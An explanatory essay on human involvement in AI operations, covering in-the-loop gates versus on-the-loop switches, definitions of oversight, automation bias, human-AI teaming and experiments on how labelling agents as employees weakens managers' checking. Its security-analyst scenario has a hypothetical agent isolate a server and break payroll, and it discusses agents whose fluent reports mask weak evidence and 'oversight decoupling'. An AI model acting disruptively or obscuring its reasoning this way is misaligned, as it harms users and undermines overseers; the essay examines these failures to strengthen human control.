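# Human involvement in AI operations beyond oversight: teaming, validation and meaningful human control

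## What counts as human involvement, and where does oversight end?

Human involvement in an AI system is any part a person plays in how the system produces its outputs or actions once it is in use. Examples include a radiologist reading a scan alongside a detection program, a software developer letting a coding program edit files but approving its commands one by one, and a nurse setting the dose limits within which an infusion pump runs by itself. Public debate tends to concentrate on human oversight, in which somebody watches the system and steps in when it goes wrong. But people also share tasks with AI systems (which researchers call human-AI teaming), confirm outputs before they take effect, and decide in advance what a system may do. Philosophers and lawyers also argue that this involvement should amount to meaningful human control, which means that the system responds to human reasons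 and that somebody can fairly be held responsible for what it does.

A city office might use an AI system to decide claims for housing benefit. A clerk reads each decision on a screen and must press "confirm" before the letter goes out. A supervisor watches the day's figures (refusals, average awards, complaints) and can halt the system at any moment. An official who had to show that people are involved could truthfully point to either of them, but their roles differ. If the clerk is off sick, no letters go out, whereas if the supervisor is off sick, letters go out as before, including those with bad decisions.

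Everyday language obscures this difference, largely through the phrase "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to several traditions that have since merged. In aviation, the human in the loop was a user who had to prevent harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, it was the person who authorised a consequential action; in machine learning, it was anyone whose responses were fed back into training. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, criticise the use of the same phrase for both an annotator who labels the examples on which a learning system's predictions are least certain and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

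### Ten levels and five roles

Engineers studied how to divide work between people and computers long before modern AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Divers were nearing the limits of safe depth, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs on the seabed on its own, so the practical question was how much of a task to hand to the computer. They ranked the options in ten levels, paraphrased below.

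| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job and gives it to the computer only to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer helps with the options and suggests one, which the person may ignore |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
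| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and reports what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only on request |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and determines what the person should hear about it |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all, does it if so, and determines whether the person should hear of it |

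The benefits clerk works at level 5. The supervisor works at level 6 if the figures arrive before the letters go out, and at level 7 if they arrive afterwards.

The same research produced the idea of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes from time to time, while the computer handles the continuous cycle of sensing and acting. The name comes from an analogy with a manager who gives staff general directions and leaves the detail to them. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) describes Sheridan's division of the supervisor's work into five roles: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. An operator who wants an undersea arm to unscrew a nut first plans the sequence of moves. She then teaches it to the computer by recording the positions, the grip and the pulling force that indicates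 the nut is still on its thread. She watches the arm run through the routine, takes manual control if it slips, and writes a better routine for the next bolt. Most people use "oversight" to mean only monitoring and intervening. Planning, teaching and learning are also forms of human involvement, and they do more to determine what the arm does on an ordinary day.

The ten levels have been used for a long time, including for a period by the US Army, and have drawn much criticism. Tsamados and colleagues report that Sheridan later described the scale as a rudimentary, qualitative way of thinking about machines and people, and said he never meant it as a guideline. Other researchers have objected that it lacks empirical validation, leaves out moral responsibility, and gives no help when the right level changes during an operation, as it can within a day for a missile crew or a benefits office.

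### The gate and the switch

Baum and Laux criticize the scale for a different reason: it ranks arrangements by how much authority the machine has, which obscures a change of kind between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, but at level 6 it acts unless the person objects, so silence no longer stops the action. The 1978 version of level 6 gave the person plenty of time to object, while the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 allows only "a restricted time to veto". Baum and Laux call the required approval a gate and the chance to veto a switch.

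Their definitions depend on what would happen without the person. For a decision process P and a person H, H is in the loop if no run of P can effectively produce a decision without H's contribution. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process interferes. H is on the loop if every default run of P produces a decision, but in some possible run H intervenes and prevents, modifies or overrides that decision, or changes P itself. Human-in-the-loop involvement is "constitutive", a necessary part of making the decision, and human-on-the-loop involvement is "corrective".

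This account clarifies some awkward cases. A supervisor who reverses a refusal becomes necessary for that one letter, and at that moment looks just like the clerk. The difference is that all the other letters needed the clerk but not the supervisor. A supervisor who watches attentively and does nothing makes no causal difference to today's output, but Baum and Laux say her presence still matters because she would have corrected a defective output. If the office's rules require her signature before anything takes effect, she has become a gate, even if signing is routine.

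One person can have different degrees of control over different functions of a machine. In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car changes lanes only if the driver confirms, but chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it. In an emergency, it brakes too fast for the driver to confirm or override.

This distinction depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) describe an automated production line with human quality inspectors, which can be seen as a machine overseen by people or as a single system with a human in the loop. They leave the choice to management but insist that it can affect how the firm runs the line. This weakens a distinction meant to settle arguments, since an organisation that would rather report an overseer than a gate could do so by redrawing the boundary. Baum and Laux's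 word "effectively" resolves much of this problem. If the test is whether an output can take effect without the person, an inspector who must pass every item is a gate wherever one draws the boundary, while an inspector who pulls one item in a hundred off the belt is a switch.

### Before, during and after the run

Baum and Laux classify corrective involvement by its timing. Timing matters because a switch is of little use to a person who reaches it too late. In synchronous correction, a person monitors the system as it runs and can stop or change an output before it takes effect. It doesn't matter how long the output is held before then. If an office holds the day's letters overnight so that the supervisor can pull out the bad ones, the correction is still synchronous.

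Asynchronous correction happens after the system has made its decisions. For example, somebody reads the logs each week, finds a pattern of wrong refusals and has the system adjusted. The adjustment changes future decisions but does nothing for people the office has already turned down.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university course for three months as they reviewed anonymised chats between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to judge the quality of this feedback before letting it change what students saw, so the tutors' comments went into the model only once. Throughout the study, the tutors doubted that their interventions mattered. Faas and colleagues changed the interface, with mixed success,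 and concluded that no interface could remove this particular doubt, because the tutors' corrections had no path to the system's behaviour. A study of eight people in one course cannot show how common the problem is, but it does show how easily correction after the run can become commentary with little effect on the system.

A person can also correct a system in advance by setting limits on what it may do. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory. The car's driver cannot intervene in an emergency stop but may be able to adjust the sensitivity that triggers it. The benefits office could let the system grant claims from families with children but require it to pass any refusal to a member of staff. Because every design choice constrains later behaviour, Baum and Laux separate these limits from ordinary engineering by requiring that they apply to a live system, that they concern the particular setting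 in which it works, and that people can inspect the results and revise the limits. A choice that nobody can revisit therefore counts as design. The person setting the limits judges whether the range of permitted decisions is acceptable, rather than judging a single decision. Baum and Laux suggest that this may stay workable for systems too fast or too opaque for anyone to follow live, though they leave the argument for later work.

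Practitioners often use a looser set of terms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common version: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. "Over the loop" combines setting limits beforehand with reviewing results afterwards. A manager might do both, but only the limits can prevent the next claimant from receiving a wrong letter.

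### Judging independently or through the system

Two people in the same causal position can reach their views differently, so Baum and Laux separately ask whether the person judges independently of the system or through it. They call the independent arrangement complementary and the dependent one hybrid. The person's judgement counts as independent if they could in principle have reached it by other means.

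A judge who receives a computer-generated risk score before a parole decision is a gate and, on their account, judges independently, weighing the score alongside the law and the facts of the case. A surgeon operating with an augmented-reality overlay is also a gate, but the overlay shows tissue boundaries the surgeon could not otherwise see, so the surgical judgement could not be made without the machine. The other two cases are corrective. An operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard forms her own opinion of how the warehouse is running. An intensive-care clinician can override an early-warning system's alerts, but after long use the clinician's sense of what a deteriorating patient looks like has come to follow the system's predictions, even when the clinician overrules an alert.

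That clinician's case is the worrying one, because a check is most useful when the checker could notice what the system misses. But the judge may be less independent than the example suggests. Baum and Laux cite experiments by Green and Chen, who found that algorithmic risk assessments can systematically alter people's decisions and sometimes make them worse or less fair. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related effect called anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own. Whether a judge could in principle have reached a conclusion alone is a weaker standard than what the judge concludes after seeing the score. Baum and Laux allow that the distinction is one of degree, and that degree still needs to be measured.

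### Who is an overseer?

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who has been systematically prepared for the role and can knowingly watch the system at work and step in where necessary, to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. Oversight therefore requires more than a stop button, because the person must also know the system, watch it and be able to act in time.

The clerk who must click "confirm" does not provide oversight, for two reasons. First, the click is a step in producing the decision, so the clerk is part of the process that needs overseeing. Second, a clerk who approves four hundred letters a day without reading them reduces no risk, and a script could press the button with the same result. An organisation can therefore involve a person in every decision and still have no oversight. One well-prepared supervisor would provide some, even if nobody took part in the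 individual decisions.

A careful clerk who reads every file and refuses to confirm the bad decisions, however, does seem to be overseeing something. Baum and Laux answer that she may hold two roles at once, which is hazardous because checking a process she also runs creates conflicts of interest. They recommend either a second, independent person at another level of the organisation or a design that lets the clerk see where her judgement departs from an outside benchmark.

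*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), whose twenty authors include Baum and Laux, takes a more generous view of the clerk. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity aimed at sufficiently mitigating the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people, often spread across an organisation, monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. In the paper's hospital example, clinicians who use an AI tool to look for bleeding in a brain scan form the task layer, while a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and safety officers who watch for declining accuracy form the oversight layer. The layers consist of roles, and one person can fill several. On this view, a radiologist who corrects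 an AI-written report for a particular patient is doing real-time oversight. A careful clerk with the right training and a formal assignment presumably is too, but a clerk who only clicks is not, because the clicking doesn't make harm less likely.

Manheim and Homewood draw the boundary differently, reserving "control" for operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. "Oversight" happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and works through detection, repair and incentives to do better. They also include "active oversight", in which a person monitors the system in real time, which blurs this distinction. They reconcile the two by saying that such monitoring prevents a failure only by triggering control, so a person watching the system is exercising oversight until they step in to stop it. The two vocabularies differ when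 applied to the benefits office.

| Role | Baum and Laux | Manheim and Homewood |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk must confirm each decision | Gate; not oversight in itself | Human control |
| Supervisor watches live and can halt the system | Switch; oversight if she is prepared and able to act | Active oversight, which leads to control when she acts |
| Auditor reads last month's files | Switch, after the run | Oversight after the event |
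| Manager limits what the system may refuse | Switch, set beforehand | Control before operation |

The bottom row is the easiest to misread, because Baum and Laux class the act as correction from outside, while Manheim and Homewood class it as control rather than oversight. Manheim and Homewood's division is useful for asking whether anyone can still prevent a failure, but Baum and Laux's is better for asking what a person contributes. Baum and Laux define human oversight as monitoring a running system from outside its normal chain of decision, with the preparation and the power to intervene and reduce risk. Confirming outputs, sharing the work and doing the task with the machine's help are all human involvement, but they fall outside this definition of oversight.

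### Two meanings of validation

Validation can mean that a person checks an AI system's output or proposed action and confirms it before it takes effect, as the clerk does. In engineering, system validation means testing, before deployment, that a whole system suits its intended use. The benefits office might run the system on several thousand old claims and compare the results with what experienced staff decided. A good result is evidence about the system in general, but it is little evidence about a new claim from a family whose circumstances are unlike any in the old claims.

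The gap is wider for AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions such as running commands or sending messages. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing before deployment cannot fully cover agents, because developers build them to work flexibly across situations without step-by-step instructions, and nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. Testing many-step behaviour also costs far more than testing single answers. They hold that having a person check each output misses errors too, and they use both failures to argue for human supervision while the agent is running. A firm that says it has "validated" an agent may mean either testing before deployment or output review, and neither can replace the other.

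### Automation bias and loss of situation awareness

Gates and switches both rely on a person's attention, and research on automation has identified two ways that attention fails. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Tsamados and colleagues describe experienced operators who set aside their own assessment in favour of the computer's, and note that trust grows the longer a system has performed well. The clerk who has confirmed ten thousand sound decisions is therefore less likely to notice an unsound one, even with the contradicting document open on the screen.

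Situation awareness is a person's perception and understanding of what is happening in and around a system. People lose it when they stop taking an active part in the task. They then notice problems late or cannot tell what to do about them, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Tsamados and colleagues cite the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Rio–Paris flight 447, where operators could neither work out why their systems had failed nor manage without them. They also cite the US Patriot missile system, which has fired on friendly forces and registered targets that were not there. An Army investigation found that training standards were missing, procedures for autonomous operation were unclear and operators "commonly lose situational awareness of air tracks". Accidents of this kind have many causes, so these cases illustrate the problem but are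 weak evidence of its size.

Automation bias is the more obvious danger for the clerk, who has the evidence in front of her but defers to the system anyway. The supervisor is more likely to lose awareness and miss a single case going wrong while watching averages. Baum and Laux, citing Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", point out that moving a person from approving each case to supervising the system does not make the work easier, because the person must stay alert without the engagement that comes from doing the task, and gets less practice at it. Tsamados and colleagues describe a cycle in which skills fade, operators miss signals and intervene badly, and the organisation responds by automating more.

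## What does human-AI teaming claim that oversight does not?

Human-AI teaming starts from the idea that when people lose track of a system because they have stopped taking part in the work, one remedy is to give some of the work back to them. People and AI systems work interdependently on a shared task, and their roles can shift as the work goes on. Advocates expect this to improve people's attention, and they also claim that someone who works with a system and exchanges information with it throughout can shape its behaviour in ways that an outside observer cannot.

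### What makes a group a team

The fullest statement of the claim is the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which a committee of US researchers wrote mainly with military operations in mind. Its definition of a team comes from research on people, much of it on military crews. A team has two or more members who share goals, have distinct roles and depend on each other's work, so adding up individual performances won't show how well the team performs.

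This definition does not require every member to be human. A soldier and the equipment they rely on, such as a gun, helmet or map, are not a team, because the equipment has no interdependent abilities and shares no understanding with its user. Several people who each report to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team either. The committee holds that an AI system can belong to a team only if it is capable of interdependent work and has some autonomy in carrying it out. Autonomy here always means autonomy from somebody to do something in particular. A spacecraft that puts itself into safe mode when it detects a fault has a great deal of autonomy for that function and perhaps none for any other.

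Teams coordinate largely through shared mental models. A mental model is a person's organised understanding of a task's present state, what the cues mean and what is likely to happen next. When members' models agree closely enough, each can anticipate what the others will need. For example, a theatre nurse can have the right instrument ready before the surgeon asks for it.

The committee reports three tenets that NASA researchers proposed for teams of people and autonomous systems, along with other researchers' lists. First, the person and the machine should each communicate with the other about the mission's goals and reasons. Second, the automation should make clear what it is doing and why. Third, the operator should direct an interface that lets the person and the machine reallocate functions during the work.

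The third tenet raises the question of who decides when roles change, the operator (called "adaptable" automation) or the system ("adaptive" automation). An adaptive system in US Air Force fighter aircraft takes over the controls when the plane is about to hit the ground. It has saved several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent. According to the National Academies committee, the few studies that compare the two approaches generally favour leaving the choice to the operator, who can then anticipate the change and prepare for it. But an operator in a crisis may be too busy to reassign roles.

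The committee was more cautious about results than enthusiasts for teaming tend to be. People commonly assume that a human-AI team will do better than either the people or the AI system alone. In the National Academies committee's judgement, this will happen only if the people can do four things:

- understand and predict the AI system's behaviour;
- develop an appropriate degree of trust in it;
- make accurate decisions using its input;
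- exert control over it in a timely and appropriate way.

All four concern what the people can do, so a better model does not by itself satisfy any of them.

Most of this literature also keeps a human in charge. The committee's reasons are that people are legally and morally responsible for what they do, and that they work better when they are closely engaged. It also cites a NATO working group's conditions for meaningful control, and it denies that calling a person and an AI system a team makes them equal in authority or responsibility. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 empirical studies from 2007 to 2024. They too reserve final decisions in fields such as healthcare and aviation for people, but they expect agents to lead and coordinate more as the agents improve.

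Leading a team still differs from overseeing a system in Baum and Laux's sense. A team leader helps produce the result, so if the whole team goes wrong, someone outside it has to notice.

### The argument against supervision alone

Tsamados and colleagues propose human-AI teaming as the basis for controlling AI systems in use, as well as a way to improve performance. They define control as the decisions and actions operators take to keep a system effective, safe, ethical and lawful. Their central distinction is between negative control, in which a person steps in to correct the system when something goes wrong, and positive control, in which a person contributes to its behaviour throughout. They argue that supervision offers only negative control.

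They accept that negative control is enough for simpler automation. Their concern is with systems built on foundation models, which are large models that developers train on vast datasets and then adapt to many uses. An operator cannot keep up with the speed and scale at which such a system processes data. Its behaviour varies from run to run, so she has no settled idea of what is normal and may not notice when something is wrong. They write that the system cannot identify its own limits, so it cannot warn her when it reaches them. An interface that showed her everything relevant would overwhelm her. As her sense of agency shrinks, she may also disengage morally from what the system does.

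Though writers often use "teaming" for any contact between a person and a machine, Tsamados and colleagues reserve it for arrangements in which the division of tasks adapts as the work goes on and the output comes from the collaboration. They adapt earlier research on cooperative AI to set out four requirements that such a team must meet to provide control.

The members of a human-AI team need shared representations of the task, of each other's roles and known weaknesses, and of the boundaries within which each should stay. They need channels for communication and feedback, so that the others can adjust to a malfunction, a tired operator or a drop in confidence. They need to be able to commit to a course of action, so that the others can rely on it and a departure from it is a sign of a malfunction or an attack. They also need conventions and norms, which build up over repeated work, shorten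 communication and make each member's conduct more familiar to the others.

### One incident, handled twice

Suppose a security analyst works the night shift with an AI agent that can read logs, disable accounts and disconnect machines from the company network. At two in the morning, a contractor's account starts copying thousands of files from a finance server.

Under supervision, the analyst has already given the agent the goal of containing any suspected data theft, and she can halt the agent at any time. The agent disables the account, finds that the server has also been contacting an unfamiliar internet address, and isolates the server. Each step appears on her screen, and she has a short time to object. The steps look reasonable, so she lets them through. At three the payroll run fails because it needs that server. She reconnects it within minutes. In the morning a colleague tells her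 the contractor was moving old files at the company's request.

As a team, the analyst and the agent start the shift with a working agreement. The agent may gather evidence freely, must give notice before isolating any server, and commits to leaving the payroll machines connected until she releases it from that commitment. When the copying starts, the agent reports what it has found, its leading explanation (a stolen password), its confidence in that explanation and its proposed next step. The analyst knows that the finance department is moving its archive this month, which isn't in the logs. She calls the contractor while the agent traces the unfamiliar address. The contractor confirms the copying but has never heard of the address, so they have two separate events to deal with. She authorizes the agent to isolate any laptop that contacts the address but keeps decisions about servers for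 herself, and payroll runs on time. If the agent had isolated the server anyway, she would have known from the broken commitment that something was wrong with the agent itself.

Teaming mainly changes when she contributes her knowledge. Under supervision, she could accept or reject each step, but nothing on the screen reminded her of what she knew about the archive. In the team, the agent reported its explanation, so she could correct it before any action followed.

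The comparison slightly overstates teaming's advantage, since a supervisor who had planned well would have told the agent about the payroll schedule and the archive beforehand. The team version also took an hour of the analyst's undivided attention, which she could not have given with six incidents at once. One way to reduce this demand is "playbook" control, in which the operator calls up ready-made patterns of behaviour and adjusts them. The National Academies committee found good evidence that this reduces workload, including for people directing several drones. As of 2022, however, nobody had combined it with more advanced deep-learning systems, and its effect on the operator's awareness was an open question.

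### Does the case for teaming hold?

Tsamados and colleagues themselves name four obstacles. The first is testing. They cite a review by O'Neill and colleagues of 76 empirical studies, most of which took place in laboratories with simulations and computer games. In one well-known set-up, a pilot, a navigator and a photographer fly a simulated drone and photograph points along a route. Sessions are usually short, so they reveal little about conventions that take months to form. Second, trials are expensive, and a system that behaves differently each time needs many of them. Third, researchers lack clear variables for judging whether a team's behaviour is lawful and socially acceptable. Fourth, before it can choose any form of control, an organisation must decide how much risk it will accept, and for some tasks its tolerance may be too low for an unpredictable system, even with a human partner.

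The review by Wang and colleagues suggests that the first obstacle remains. The studies they collected focus on assigning roles and coordinating work, and few examine how teams form or how they improve over the long term.

Tsamados and colleagues also admit that human control is not central to research on teaming, which is mostly about how to perform a task better. This is a more awkward difficulty because their thesis is about control, and most of the literature they rely on was not designed to test it. They see this as a research gap, not a basic incompatibility. They may be right, but control and performance can conflict. As they acknowledge elsewhere in the article, an operator who intervenes on legal or ethical grounds may have to stop the system altogether and set performance aside. If managers form a team to close incidents quickly and judge it by its speed, they give the analyst a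 reason not to stop the system.

Tsamados and colleagues also expect teaming to produce control, whereas the National Academies committee treats timely control as one of the conditions a team must meet before it will outperform its members. Both could be partly true, since commitments and conventions do make a partner easier to direct. But an organisation that cannot stop or redirect its agent today should not expect to gain that power by calling the arrangement a team.

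Their contrast with supervision is also too sharp. Sheridan's supervisor also plans, teaches and learns, all of which positively shapes the machine's behaviour. The National Academies committee complains that people have misread "supervisory control" as implying a conflict between human and machine control. Their criticism applies well to a limited form of supervision, in which someone watches a dashboard with a stop button. Teaming's one real advantage over Sheridan's fuller form is that the person's contribution and the division of work can change during a task. This matters most when important information arrives late, as it did with the contractor.

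Their claims about trust are also in some tension. They argue that a well-established team is less likely to over-trust the system, but they also say that trust grows with a system's good record, which would seem to put a long-standing team at risk of over-trust. They call the case for teaming a hypothesis, which is accurate given the evidence they had.

Some of what they wrote in 2024 about the limits of models is now out of date. They described foundation models as lacking reasoning and planning, but AI agents now do both over long sequences of actions. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this development. Their description of models as dependent on regular prompts, and on a person to verify each output, is also out of date, since an agent can take many steps between instructions. Their statement that models cannot identify their own limits is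 now too strong. Agents can report that a step has failed or that they are unsure, although nobody should rely on them always to do so. Their doubts about whether people can predict these systems, or interpret their inner workings, still stand.

An agent that can state a plan and revise it is a better candidate for a teammate than the models of 2024, because it can meet more of the requirement for shared representations. However, Tsamados and colleagues could point out that people were already taking part, because a chatbot did nothing until somebody typed. An agent that works for hours on one instruction removes that guarantee, so somebody must design a role for the analyst if the analyst is to share in its work.

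### Teammate or tool

Some critics accept much of this programme but object to its name. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that designers may not be able to deliver a perfect teammate or sidekick, however appealing the idea, leaving users "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers "supertools", "tele-bots" and "active appliances". These names convey that the system serves people's goals and that people stay in control. They also leave designers free to provide help in forms that no human colleague would. The National Academies committee notes that Klein, Feltovich and Woods in 2005 and Groom and Nass in 2007, among others, had raised similar points earlier.

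The committee replied that a team need not be all human, since the armed forces have long worked with birds, dogs and other animals. What counts is what each member must do, know and contribute. After a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, the search involved soldiers, police, trained dogs and drones. Nobody expected the dogs or drones to search using the same cues as people, but the operation depended on coordinating all of them. The committee also expects the need for coordination to grow as AI systems become more capable. It thinks designers will build better systems if they aim for the standards of a good teammate, even though the systems of 2022 fell well short of them.

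Despite their different vocabularies, both sides want people in control and worry about inflated expectations. The committee proposes to measure the problem Shneiderman fears with an "over-promise rate", the proportion of task situations in which a system falls short of what its users expect. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the benefit of "teammate" as a goal for engineers outweighs its harm as a description for users. The working-animals argument answers the objection that only humans can be teammates, but it doesn't show that users will understand the word in the committee's limited sense.

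Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”*, makes a different objection, which the committee's reply does not address. To collaborate is to labour together, he points out, and much of the labour credited to AI comes from people who label its training data. Ordinary software has two parties to credit, the toolmaker and the user. AI adds the data labeller, often a poorly paid worker in India, Kenya, Venezuela or the Philippines. He cites a *Time* investigation which found that Kenyan workers paid less than two dollars an hour had helped to train ChatGPT's filters for toxic content, and that many suffered lasting harm to their mental health. On his account, "human-AI collaboration" is really a disguised form of collaboration between humans at a distance. He thinks AI should have the same standing as a carpenter's hammer, which nobody calls a collaborator.

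Sarkar grants that researchers adopted the phrase in response to predictions that machines would replace people altogether, to describe a future in which people kept a part. His point about hidden labour is strong, but it supports the word "tool" less than he suggests, because a person who calls an AI system a tool can forget the labellers just as easily. He admits that changing the terminology will not solve the problem. He also argued that language models cannot connect words to the world because they learn from text alone, though he expected that to change. Many current models also learn from images and sound, which weakens this part of his case against the word "collaborator". His argument about credit and pay does not depend on what the models can do.

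The language of teaming has spread beyond research. In *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, O'Donnell (2026) describes how technology companies advertise agents as digital colleagues, and objects that this makes it easy to blame agents for bad human decisions. Not everyone who uses agents thinks of them as colleagues. Fortune (2026) reports research in which people approached them as a tool, intern, service provider, teammate or expert, each with its own expectations about supervision and accountability. An employee who asks an agent to summarise a meeting, for example, is using it as a tool, and evaluates the summary and answers for it.

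### What the label does to checking, blame and trust

Researchers can test whether the word matters in practice by keeping the work identical and changing only who is said to have produced it. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this with managers in finance and human resources in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. They surveyed 1,261 managers and found that 31% worked in organizations whose leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% had AI agents on their organization's charts. Of these managers, 813 completed the experiment and passed an attention check. Each had twenty minutes to review up to five documents that contained deliberate errors. One group read that an AI tool had drafted the documents, another that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and a third that a human employee called Alex had.

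Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. Effects appeared among managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their org charts.

| Managers with AI agents on the chart | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of review (0 to 1) | 0.44 | down 0.07, or about 16% |
| Share requesting a further review | 50% | up 22 points, or about 44% |
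| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | down 9 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | up 8 points |

The accuracy score combines how many errors a manager caught with how many of the manager's flags were correct. Requesting a further review cost money if the manager had caught most of the errors. The human employee's name produced no comparable drop in accuracy. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treated the "AI employee" neither as a tool nor as a subordinate. The managers checked its work less carefully and passed more of it on to somebody else.

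In an interview for HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compared this to a spreadsheet. People who find a mistake in a spreadsheet assume they made it, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe Steve had made it. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that a manager in one organization described this habit among colleagues, who asked why an agent named Kevin had made a mistake.

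The finding is suggestive, but it covers fewer managers than its publicity implies. O'Donnell and BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) both state that managers found 18% fewer errors, without limiting this to the subgroup, but the March 2026 draft gives 16% and only for the subgroup. If about 23% of those who finished were in that subgroup, each of the three labels had only about sixty such managers. Their employers had also chosen to put AI on the chart, so these managers may differ from others in unmeasured ways. Wiles and colleagues checked company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI, and none of these reproduced the pattern.

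*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift in blame in the other direction. In four studies, a total of about 1,800 participants considered a two-member team that handled bank loans and had made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting applicants from a protected group. The story did not indicate which member was at fault. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the human, apparently because they saw the AI system as less autonomous and so looked for somebody who could have chosen differently.

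These studies compare an AI teammate with a human one, and none has a "tool" condition, so they cannot isolate the effect of the word "teammate". Their results are still in tension with those of Wiles and colleagues, where, in the subgroup, responsibility shifted away from managers more with an AI employee than with a human one. Differences between the situations might explain this. Nyilasy and colleagues asked about a partner in an imagined failure, after the harm was known. The managers were supervising, had real documents in front of them, and did not know how many errors they had missed. A person might accept blame after a disaster and still have checked carelessly beforehand because the work felt like someone else's. No experiment has yet followed the same people through both stages.

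Labeling a teammate as human or AI seems to affect trust less than it affects blame. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), participants played a group cooperation game with a teammate labeled as either human or AI. Their perceptions of trust and fairness were similar under both labels. Participants with the AI teammate considered it part of the team but saw its role as more like that of a tool, and most would not have blamed it for a failure.

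Designers and developers in *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) describe a similar split. They found it useful to treat a model as a teammate while brainstorming, when every output was provisional, but grew uneasy once its contribution entered a decision that somebody had to defend. One user-experience researcher said that with a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Some teams delayed or avoided using capable systems for this reason. Wiles recommends giving every agent a named human owner who answers for its mistakes, which an organization can do whatever it calls the agent.

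### Can a person share awareness with an open-ended agent?

Teaming depends on the members having compatible views of the task. Researchers describe three levels of situation awareness: perceiving the present situation, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. The members' awareness has to agree well enough at each level for them to coordinate. The theory assumes that they will bring their views closer together over time by comparing what they expected with what happened and correcting the difference.

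Lou and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds for AI agents, for three reasons. An agent's course of action emerges as it works, so nobody can inspect it all in advance. Its fluent explanations and reports make weak evidence hard to spot. The agent can also change between sessions, when the developer updates the model, somebody connects a new tool, or its stored memory of earlier work alters what it retrieves. Human colleagues are unpredictable too, but shared norms and personal accountability constrain them in ways that do not apply to an agent.

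The security analyst could face all three problems. She and the agent might agree that the server is compromised and how it happened, but still disagree about what should come next, because she gives more weight to paying the staff on time and the agent gives more to containing the intrusion. Lou and colleagues use "projection congruence" for the degree to which person and agent anticipate similar futures and weigh competing aims similarly. An update a month later could change the agent's priorities again, and what she had learned about its habits would then mislead her.

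Repeated work together might even push the two further apart. An early conclusion from the agent that is plausible but slightly wrong can anchor the analyst's thinking. Her replies then reflect the error, the agent adjusts to them, and each exchange seems to confirm the last. Lou and colleagues warn of "oversight decoupling", in which a person shares the agent's view of the task but has lost track of how it is making its decisions. The analyst would then feel well informed and have no reason to intervene.

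The commentary by Lou and colleagues ends with research questions and contains no experiment showing how often any of this occurs. Measuring it would also be hard, because researchers can ask an analyst what she expects to happen but have no settled way to establish what an agent has registered or anticipates. Lou and colleagues suggest that developers build agents to produce structured records of the inputs they attended to, the intentions they inferred and the next states they expect. They also suggest that researchers use interpretability methods to translate internal representations into concepts a person can recognise. The records would help only to the extent that they matched the process that drove the agent's behaviour.

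On their account, a person and an agent can share awareness at a given moment, but neither the person nor the organization can assume that it will last. They recommend fixed points at which authority returns to a human. An agent would need fresh authorization before extending a plan beyond its original scope, committing resources irreversibly or handing part of the task to outside tools or systems. Each of these points is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, so a team with an open-ended agent would still contain some of the supervision that teaming was supposed to improve on. The analyst could share the whole investigation with the agent but would still have to approve any step she could not undo.

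## Do people working with AI systems do better than either alone?

An analyst working with an AI agent may do better than she would alone but worse than the agent would alone. Researchers therefore compare the pair with two baselines. Augmentation means the pair does better than the person alone. Synergy, which some call complementarity, means the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. A hospital that will always have a radiologist read its scans needs to know whether there is augmentation. If it is considering letting software read some scans alone, it also needs to know whether there is synergy.

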